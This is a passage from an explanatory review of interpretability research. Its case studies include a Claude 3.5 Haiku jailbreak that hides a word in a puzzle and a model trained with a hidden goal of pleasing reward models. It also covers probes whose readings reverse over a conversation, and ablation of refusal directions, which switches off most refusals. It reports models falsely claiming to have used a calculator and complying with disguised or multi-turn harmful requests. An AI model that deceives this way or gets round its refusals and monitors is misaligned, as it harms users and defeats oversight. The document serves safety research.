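The graph isn't evidence of strategic deception, though, because nothing in it indicates that the benefit of misleading the user was part of the cause. It also doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention. And the researchers started with a clear guess about the answer, which an auditor looking for unknown problems wouldn't have.

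When given no hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out one that their method missed, which is the usual difficulty with claiming that something is absent.

### A jailbreak that delays recognition

In the study's jailbreak, the user disguises the key word of a dangerous request as a word puzzle and tells the model to answer immediately. Haiku solves the puzzle and starts to comply, then refuses at the beginning of its next sentence.

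The graph suggests that Haiku fails to recognise the hidden word before writing it, rather than recognising it and ignoring the danger. Separate features promote separate pieces of the solution, and the model never combines them into a representation of the word beforehand. Even after it has written the word, features for harmful requests stay weak until it has restated the request in its own reply.

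One test of this was to activate a feature for the request as a whole just after the model wrote the word. At ten times its later strength, this feature could make the model refuse at once. Activating features that respond to the word in general raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. The model probably didn't refuse at that point because it hadn't connected the word to the request to do something with it.

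This is good evidence for a local cause, and Haiku's reply alone shows that the model doesn't always refuse. There is little support for a general cause, since changing one innocent word in the puzzle made the model likely to refuse sooner, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that other jailbreaks may work by other mechanisms.

The graph also left out part of the mechanism. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off but kept attention frozen, the model still refused, in different words. When they also let attention change, the model kept complying. These features had their main effect through attention, which the graph held fixed.

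Once Haiku had begun to comply, the words it had already written made it likely to finish the sentence, and its own restatement of the request eventually activated the features for harmful requests. An analysis of the user's message alone would have missed both effects. If a model's own text matters this much within one short reply, it seems unsafe to assume that it doesn't matter over hours of agent work.

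### A model with a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Haiku to have a secret goal. They first trained it on invented documents about a study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as one for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model became more likely to satisfy the others too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

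Lindsey and colleagues built a transcoder for this model and found a feature for the preferences in the invented study. In ordinary documents, the feature was active almost only where the text discussed the study or the preferences. But when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as dialogues between a human and an assistant, it was active on all 100, compared with one when they removed the dialogue format. Five related features showed a similar contrast, although one was active in only 19% of the dialogues.

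They then inhibited these features on three prompts:

- After writing a one-line poem, the model tends to add a verse about the poem, which is a preference that Marks and colleagues never trained it to satisfy. Inhibition cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Inhibition cut these to 6% and 0%.
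- Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the influence came through a separate route that didn't involve the goal features, probably because Marks and colleagues had trained this habit directly. Inhibiting the goal features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The interventions support local-cause claims about the three prompts. The 100 dialogues support the broader but weaker claim that the features are active in short dialogues generally. This claim is weaker because the researchers didn't intervene on all 100. They also didn't test whether the features still influence the model late in a long run. The features might well stay active, given their link to the dialogue format, but much of an agent's context is code and tool output rather than dialogue.

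As the soup prompt illustrates, removing a goal's features may not remove the resulting habits, because training can also build those in directly. The researchers also already knew what the goal was, and the transcoder's training data included the invented documents. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have neither advantage.

### Whether a circuit survives rewording

Each of these graphs explains one prompt, and the jailbreak shows that changing a word can change the outcome. But a feature found on one prompt can also be used in others. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that helps Haiku add numbers ending in 6 and 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation, where the model was predicting the year from the volume number. When they replaced it in the citation with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year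 changed from 1995 to 1998.

The results were less consistent when the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 language-independent features, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders seem to make the inconsistency worse, because they divide a concept among more specialised features.

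A researcher who looks for exactly the same features after a rewording may therefore conclude that a mechanism has disappeared when related features have taken over. A better test is to define a group of related features in advance and check whether inhibiting the group has the same effect on new wordings. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this for refusals. They made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. This is far better evidence for a general mechanism than one graph, but they measured influence within the graphs, so the team with the 30-token request would still want to intervene on those features across the 200 prompts.

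Draye and colleagues compared importance scores from a single sentence with averages over many variants of the same task, and found that the two were largely consistent. But their tasks use fixed templates, such as repeating a name from earlier in a sentence. Real users, and especially attackers, vary their wording much more.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are selected successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They claim only that the mechanisms they describe exist in these examples.

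A graph explains one output token, but reasoning often extends over sentences or paragraphs, and it can be unclear which token to explain. The researchers hadn't scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. This was partly an engineering limit, but longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs. The paper warns that for longer or more complex prompts, understanding may be "out of reach entirely".

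Tracing that succeeds a quarter of the time can show that a mechanism exists, but its failure to find one is weak evidence of absence. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. If tracing would detect that mechanism a quarter of the time and never gives false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 7.7%. The true detection rate is unknown, and could be lower for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues say that in a safety case, a failure to find problems would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model safe.

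### Later methods and longer prompts

Researchers have since made circuit tracing less laborious and more widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that makes attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping and labeling the features automatically, which reduces the manual work but doesn't change the underlying graph.

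Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace the model's own MLP neurons instead of using a transcoder, which avoids the reconstruction errors that produce error nodes. They also use a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's influence. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons were enough to explain almost all of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. On the Dallas question, they selected 23 neurons by hand from 257 influential ones. These fell into six groups that matched the steps Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, which is reassuring because both the method and the model were different. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

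Their method still freezes attention, and they tested it on short inputs. The verb experiments use templates such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the main case study uses 50 questions about state capitals.

Draye and colleagues address attention by retraining the model so that each position draws on far fewer others. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads (the separate units within an attention module) carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. With so few heads, they could also trace why each one attended where it did, and the time to compute a graph's attention attributions fell from hours to minutes.

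They made these graphs only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because training a transcoder for their 7-billion-parameter model would have taken too much computing power. The retrained model is also a different network from the original, so a developer who found no sign of deception in it would have to deploy the retrained model or show that the finding also holds for the model in use.

Token position is another complication. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate parts of a circuit. This fits the rhyming couplet example, where the intervention worked only at the line break. Positions are easy to match across templated sentences because the subject is always in the same place. Agent transcripts don't line up this way, so it is harder to average over them to find a shared circuit.

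Graph size also remains a limit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 30-token prompt has about 7,000 active features and a 100,000-token transcript about 23.5 million. A cap of 7,500 would leave out more than 99.9% of the transcript's features. Most of the omitted features are probably irrelevant to any one token, but a method that estimates influence imperfectly could drop some that matter.

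*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, from April 2026, extends attribution graphs to long inputs. It traces why models that failed on realistic benchmarks preferred an incorrect token to the correct one. The method gave informative results for some failures but not all. Each graph still explains a choice between two tokens, so someone investigating a 2,000-step run would first have to work out which token to trace.

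## How internal representations shift during a conversation

Tracing circuits through a day-long run is impractical, but measuring activations along a direction takes little compute. The team with the 30-token request could find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then measure it at every step of the agent's run. This is useful only if the direction still represents the same thing at step 1,500. Researchers studying probes and steering have mostly assumed that it does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Google DeepMind and found that it can fail within a few turns.

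### Measuring a direction turn by turn

Lampinen and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They prepared two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions covered basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Topical questions covered the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given.

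They then fitted a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, using generic questions with no conversation before them. Next, they placed a conversation in front of the questions and applied the same probe after each turn, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. Their summary measure is

margin = the sum, over all questions q, of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the true answer, a⁻ is the false one, and φ is the probe's score, which is higher for answers that look factual.

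In an invented example with two questions, the true answers score 3 and 2 before the conversation and the false answers score −2 and −1, so the margin is (3 + 2) + (2 + 1) = 8. After ten turns, the true answers score −1 and 0 and the false answers score 2 and 1, so the margin is (−1 − 2) + (0 − 1) = −4. This clearly negative margin means that the direction still carries information about truth, but the probe now scores false answers above true ones. If the direction had stopped carrying that information, the margin would be near zero.

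The margin between the scores of true and false answers doesn't change when all the scores shift equally. In one conversation, true and false answers both moved somewhat towards the "non-factual" side, which would affect a monitor that flags anything below a fixed score.

### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with false replies follow, including a reply that the Earth is larger than the sun. The prompt has three turns and about 75 words. The gap between the representations of true and false answers shrank after the first turn and then reversed. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both results appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

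Gemma's own answers changed too, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99% to 11.8%. So the probe may have found a direction for the answer that fits the situation, which is normally the true one, rather than a direction for truth. Lampinen and colleagues thought this plausible, so for their main experiments they refitted the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by the real facts. The new direction had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the user had asked for falsehoods.

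### Conversations that change the answers

The researchers tested this more robust direction on two longer conversations from other sources. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness, and the other was a role play about chakras (supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body) in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The chakra questions have clearer right answers, since people disagree about machine consciousness.

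In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topical questions became negative. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
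| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

This complicates checking a probe during a long run. The natural check is to insert plain facts and see whether the probe still sorts them correctly. Here the probe would have passed that check while misreading the statements the conversation was about. Lampinen and colleagues had used generic questions asked within these conversations to help choose the probe's layer, and its classification of the topical questions still reversed.

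To check whether using someone else's script affected the result, the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and changed the user's messages only where those replies required it. The reversal was similar, which gives some support for replay as a method, although this was only one conversation.

Model size mattered more. The 12B version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27B version, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may just be worse at using context. Either way, a researcher who tested only a small model could wrongly conclude that the direction was stable.

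### The role-play explanation

Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations follow whatever role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge doesn't change. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth with each speaker. A lasting change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every message.

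Openly fictional stories had much less effect. The representations of related claims barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious, but still far less than in the conversations. Writing a story about a conscious machine seems to shift the representations less than speaking as one does.

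The researchers also partly undid the chakra reversal by adding one exchange in which the user asks the model to review its earlier replies for problems and the model criticises them. The topical margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic facts got worse, even though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

The role-play account fits these results, but the study doesn't establish it. The study covers only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and it doesn't identify the mechanism behind the shifts. Asking the question may also change the role the model is playing. Nor does the study test the causal role of the factuality direction, because it measured the direction after the answer was in the text.

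They did run a steering experiment on a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer. With no conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, it pushed the model towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still had roughly its original effect. An intervention that works late in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

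Some directions are less fragile. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies self-commitment, the influence of a model's earlier answers on its later ones. Removing a single direction from each of the 22 models tested eliminated self-commitment across different questions and several turns.

### Would a better direction stay fixed?

A defender of short-prompt evidence could reply that Lampinen and colleagues picked the wrong direction, and that a proper truth direction wouldn't reverse. Some reversals do disappear when a better direction is chosen. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted on simple facts in layers 4–10 got negated versions of those facts almost perfectly backwards (AUROC near 0), while the same kind of probe in the middle layers handled them well.

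Choosing another layer might also help when a model lies on request. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the true–false direction in Llama 3.1 8B under instructions to be honest and instructions to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve the fact and then reverse it to suit the instruction, so a probe in an earlier layer could still detect whether a statement is true. The same rotation occurred when the model described left and right from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying.

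This doesn't solve the problem with the direction in Gemma, though. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversal appeared as soon as factuality became reliably readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers. They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth-like direction without labelled answers. It often did worse than chance after the conversations, even on generic facts.

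The strongest support for the defender comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then used a truth probe on false claims the figure would have believed, such as the existence of an aether that carries light. With a detailed prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but the false claims stayed close to other falsehoods on the probe's scale. The same was broadly true when the researchers suggested the character through up to 32 biographical questions and answers.

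It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues read their probe at the end of complete statements, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read theirs on a one-word answer. The activation on a bare "Yes" may depend more on whether that reply suits the role. The disagreement probably isn't due to whose turn contains the statement, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. Another difference is that their model hadn't spent several turns arguing for the false claims. Applying their probe to full statements about chakras after the chakra conversation would help separate these explanations.

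Even their probe depended on the choice of layer. They fitted it on plain text, and at layer 56 it still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92. At layers 24–30, the change in format alone reduced its performance to chance.

Another remedy is to fit the direction on text from the whole conversation. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, did this for the character a model was playing. They pooled activations from 15-turn dialogues and found ten dimensions that distinguished 30 characters. The share of the activations lying in these dimensions varied by at most 0.7 percentage points over the dialogue. But in two of the three models, the separation between characters in these dimensions changed by more than the researchers' preset limit.

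The defender may well be right that stable directions exist for some properties, but it is hard to know which directions are stable. Lampinen and colleagues' improved direction looked robust on short prompts, including prompts designed to break it, and failed only in longer conversations. A direction fitted or checked on long conversations may be better, but relying on it means using more than short-context evidence.

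### Drift away from the assistant persona

A reading can also change because the model's activations have moved along a direction whose meaning hasn't changed. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, while answering the same 240 questions. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as its usual helpful self, minus the average across the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity.

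Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. When an initial turn had moved a model further from the assistant end, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn. The correlation was moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52, and some roles far from the assistant were harmless.

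A numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message, although that message itself depends on the earlier conversation. In one example, a user persuaded Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, then asked for ordinary explanations about investing. These requests moved the model back towards the assistant end of the axis, and it refused a later request about a fake passport in half the samples.

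They also tested a way to limit drift, called activation capping. For an activation h and the axis v, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, the position is 2 and τ is 5, the rule adds 3v. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. On prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful replies, capping cut the rate of such replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks.

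This result supports short-prompt work, because an axis derived from answers to single questions still tracked and influenced behaviour in longer conversations. But the users were simulated, and the conversations were short compared with agent runs. Capping also depends on the axis keeping its meaning. If a conversation reversed the axis, as the chakra conversation reversed the factuality direction, capping could push the model the wrong way.

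### Tools that ignore the order of tokens

Some tools for finding features are built on the assumption that a feature's meaning stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that breaks each activation into a small number of features. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the autoencoder's training objective treats the features at different token positions as independent, with about the same number needed at each position.

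Lubana and colleagues found that a model's activations varied along more dimensions later in a text, and that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. They also prove that if the allowed number of features is too small for the local complexity of the activations, an accurate autoencoder must sometimes assign different features to almost identical activations. A feature might then disappear halfway through a transcript although the model's state has hardly changed. The transcoders behind attribution graphs also penalise using many features, so they may have a similar problem, which would make long prompts even harder to trace.

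Temporal Feature Analysis, proposed as an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders, splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. It reconstructed activations about as accurately as the autoencoders did. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, whereas the autoencoders mostly grouped them by word. The method still assumes that the new parts are independent. These tests used stories and ambiguous sentences rather than safety-relevant behaviour.

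Relying on straight directions may also be part of the problem. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes beliefs as positions on curved surfaces in activation space, where the model moves from one region to another as its inputs change. A straight direction fitted in one region could then be misleading in another. Extending this account to ordinary language remains an open problem.

### Content and length

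The 75-word opposite-day prompt reversed a direction, while the story about the sun, for which the researchers had requested ten pages, changed the model's representations very little. Length alone therefore can't explain these shifts, which seem to depend more on what the text gets the model to do.

Studies of behaviour mostly have similar results. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted unrelated questions into copies of real coding sessions and compared the replies with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. After a real session, a model that normally says it has no favourite programming language might choose Python. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for assistant-like style. For 17 of the 23 models tested, the average was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The change often appeared by the earliest point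 measured and didn't grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change didn't depend on one session's history. Inserting one short exchange restored the usual style in nearly all the models measured.

Some changes depend on context length. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after debates, persuasion and reading. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety queries after a ten-round debate. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed early, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew. The effect of reading some conservative political texts also kept increasing between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens. Deleting the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently reduce the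 shift, which suggests the shift came from the text's overall framing. Geng and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results don't show whether the meaning of any internal direction changed.

This means the team with the harmful-request direction can do some useful checks without waiting for a day-long run. It can replay a few turns of role play, argument or self-criticism and see whether the direction still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A reversal would disprove the claim that the direction has one fixed meaning. If the direction still separates the requests, the team still has to test it on the kinds of text its agent will read and write, using both generic requests and ones related to the agent's current task.

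## Intervention experiments on refusal and jailbreaks

Jailbreak susceptibility is the best suited of the four properties to short prompts, because a harmful request and its refusal often fit in one exchange. Researchers can also ablate or add the relevant direction and count how many refusals disappear or appear. Later work has corrected the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2024, in several ways.

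### How to compute a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They ran each through a chat model and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. At these positions the model has read the whole request but has written nothing. For each layer and position, the candidate direction is

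r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

where μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the average activations on the two sets of instructions. The researchers then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the best candidate. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's behaviour had to change little otherwise.

To add the direction, they replaced each activation h at the chosen layer with h + r. To ablate it, they applied

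h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂

at every layer and token position, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have only two numbers, and that the averages are (4, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Addition turns a harmless activation of (1, 2) into (4, 2), and ablation turns a harmful activation of (5, 2) into (0, 2). Ablation therefore doesn't make a harmful request look like a typical harmless one, which would have a first number near 1. It sets that number to zero, which may be a value the model rarely produces.

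Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, but ablating the refusal direction stopped most of these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

This was strong evidence of a local cause. The researchers also showed that editing the weights has the same effect as ablation, with little loss of other capabilities, so anyone who can edit such a model's weights can switch off most of its refusals. Establishing this doesn't require a long run.

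Even in this study, the text before the request could matter a lot. After the edit, Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful test requests when given its default system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. The Llama prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content didn't fully explain the difference.

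### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. Their algorithm starts with a random direction and adjusts it until adding it causes refusals, ablating it stops them, and ablating it on harmless prompts changes the output as little as possible. Many directions met these requirements. Some formed cones, in which every combination

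r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

controls refusal, where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to each other. Being at right angles doesn't make two directions independent, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly later layers produce the other. The researchers therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when the others are ablated, and again found several.

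Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions that lack necessary information, and of tasks the model can't do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

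If adding any of 11 different directions causes refusals, then a sufficiency test showing that a direction causes refusals isn't good evidence that it represents harm. Ablation was more selective, because removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that having several refusal directions doesn't make refusal harder to disable. In four models, ablating the single difference-in-means direction still sharply increased compliance, and all six jailbreak methods tested weakened that direction's activation, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong then trained models to have working backup directions by finding a refusal direction, training the model to refuse while that direction is ablated, and repeating this with the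 next direction. The six jailbreak methods had an average success rate of 1.6% against these models. The original finding was therefore an incomplete description of refusal, but it identified a real weakness that developers could work on.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests might represent harm, refusal, or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by measuring activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When a model was about to comply with a harmful request, its activations at the first position tended to resemble those for other harmful requests, while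 its activations at the second tended to resemble those for accepted requests.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

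One reader of the team's forum post summarising the work, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. The team replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words it normally uses to refuse. If so, the unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgement of harm was intact, because a push towards refusal words would also produce "No". The change to "Certainly" is more convincing, because a push towards refusal words can't explain it.

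The distinction matters because, as Zhao and colleagues found, some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal can catch these attacks even when the model fails to refuse. On Qwen2, their detector identified 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In the jailbreak traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the model didn't recognise the request until it had begun to answer.

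*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns, as well as attacks that suppress both signals. It also reports that the harmfulness signal can return while the model is writing a harmful answer, even if it was absent when the model finished reading the prompt, so measuring only the prompt would miss it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a related failure in languages with less training data, where a model may represent a short request as harmful without refusing it.

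A developer can use such findings to decide whether the model needs to get better at recognising disguised requests or, if it already recognises them and complies anyway, needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the two directions together, on the prompt and during the reply, and cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 4.7.

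### Earlier turns, roles and reasoning

The refusal signal usually persists when a short exchange comes before the harmful request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed a harmless question on a related topic, and the model's answer, before each harmful request. The share of requests on which the signal passed a set threshold fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

Conversations that build up gradually to a harmful request are harder to study with short-context evidence. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a probe classified single exchanges with 99.7% accuracy, but the model's activations still looked harmless at the end of successful gradual attacks. Such attacks would not trigger a refusal mechanism that depends on recognising harm, so measuring that mechanism more accurately on single requests wouldn't help.

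A model's persona can also override its refusal signal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along it cut the refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers restored some refusals, but adding it in early layers didn't. Removing the persona direction from late layers restored the normal refusal rate, while removing a random direction did not. The persona therefore seems to act after the model has computed the refusal, so the refusal mechanism may still be working even though its causal role has changed. Zhong and Li produced the persona by steering, and have not shown that persona drift in ordinary conversations works the same way.

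Whether an ordinary chat model refuses or complies is mostly settled before its first word. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the same is true of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They had four models each write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each chain. With the chain of thought fixed, the answers varied much less between refusal and compliance, so the reasoning was affecting the outcome. Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%.

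Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They tested one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 harmful instructions that it normally refused. When they steered it away from refusal but kept its original reasoning in place, it complied with 39%. When they steered it with no reasoning, it complied with 70%, which suggests that the original reasoning had been counteracting the steering. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it complied with 94%. When they gave it this new reasoning without steering, it still complied with 48%.

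That last figure matters most for long runs. About half of the intervention's effect was carried by text the model had written, and remained after the activations returned to normal. An agent also reads its own notes and plans, so a brief disturbance at one step could in principle affect its behaviour much later. However, the researchers studied only one small model and didn't test which parts of the reasoning had the effect.

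The amount of text can also affect refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal signal weakens as a model's reasoning gets longer. Anthropic reported in 2024 that including many examples in the context can make models more compliant.

### Refusal in tool use

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for instance by requesting confidential records through a database tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such actions. They wrote matched prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with three versions of each harmful request. One was ordinary chat, one gave the model tools and used normal wording, and one gave it tools and added pressure. They used fixed rules to check whether the model's tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or left out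 a required authorisation.

They also computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured it at the point where the model would begin its reply or tool call. The results with normal wording were:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools | Refusals in chat before and after ablation | AUROC of a weak refusal signal for unsafe calls | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
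|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 78% → 94% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 49% → 33% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 71% → 59% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 68% → 33% | 0.77 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 66% → 100% | 0.79 | 90% |

Refusals in chat poorly predicted behavior with tools. Qwen3 refused about as often as Llama in chat, but the share of its refusals that failed to carry over to tool use was more than twice Llama's. Command R7B looks safest partly because it seldom used tools. Every tool call it made in response to a normally worded harmful request was unsafe.

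A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models, but the interventions had much less consistent effects. Ablation lowered refusal in three models, as Arditi and colleagues would have expected, and raised it in Qwen3 and Gemma.

One possible explanation is that Gupta and colleagues hadn't isolated the direction cleanly. Arditi and colleagues required that ablation barely change a model's predictions on harmless prompts, and of the five directions only Command R7B's met this requirement. In Gemma, ordinary ablation mostly produced gibberish, so the researchers used a modified version. Ablating random directions had almost no effect on refusal, so the increases weren't a general effect of removing any direction. But the increases don't establish that refusal works in reverse in these two models.

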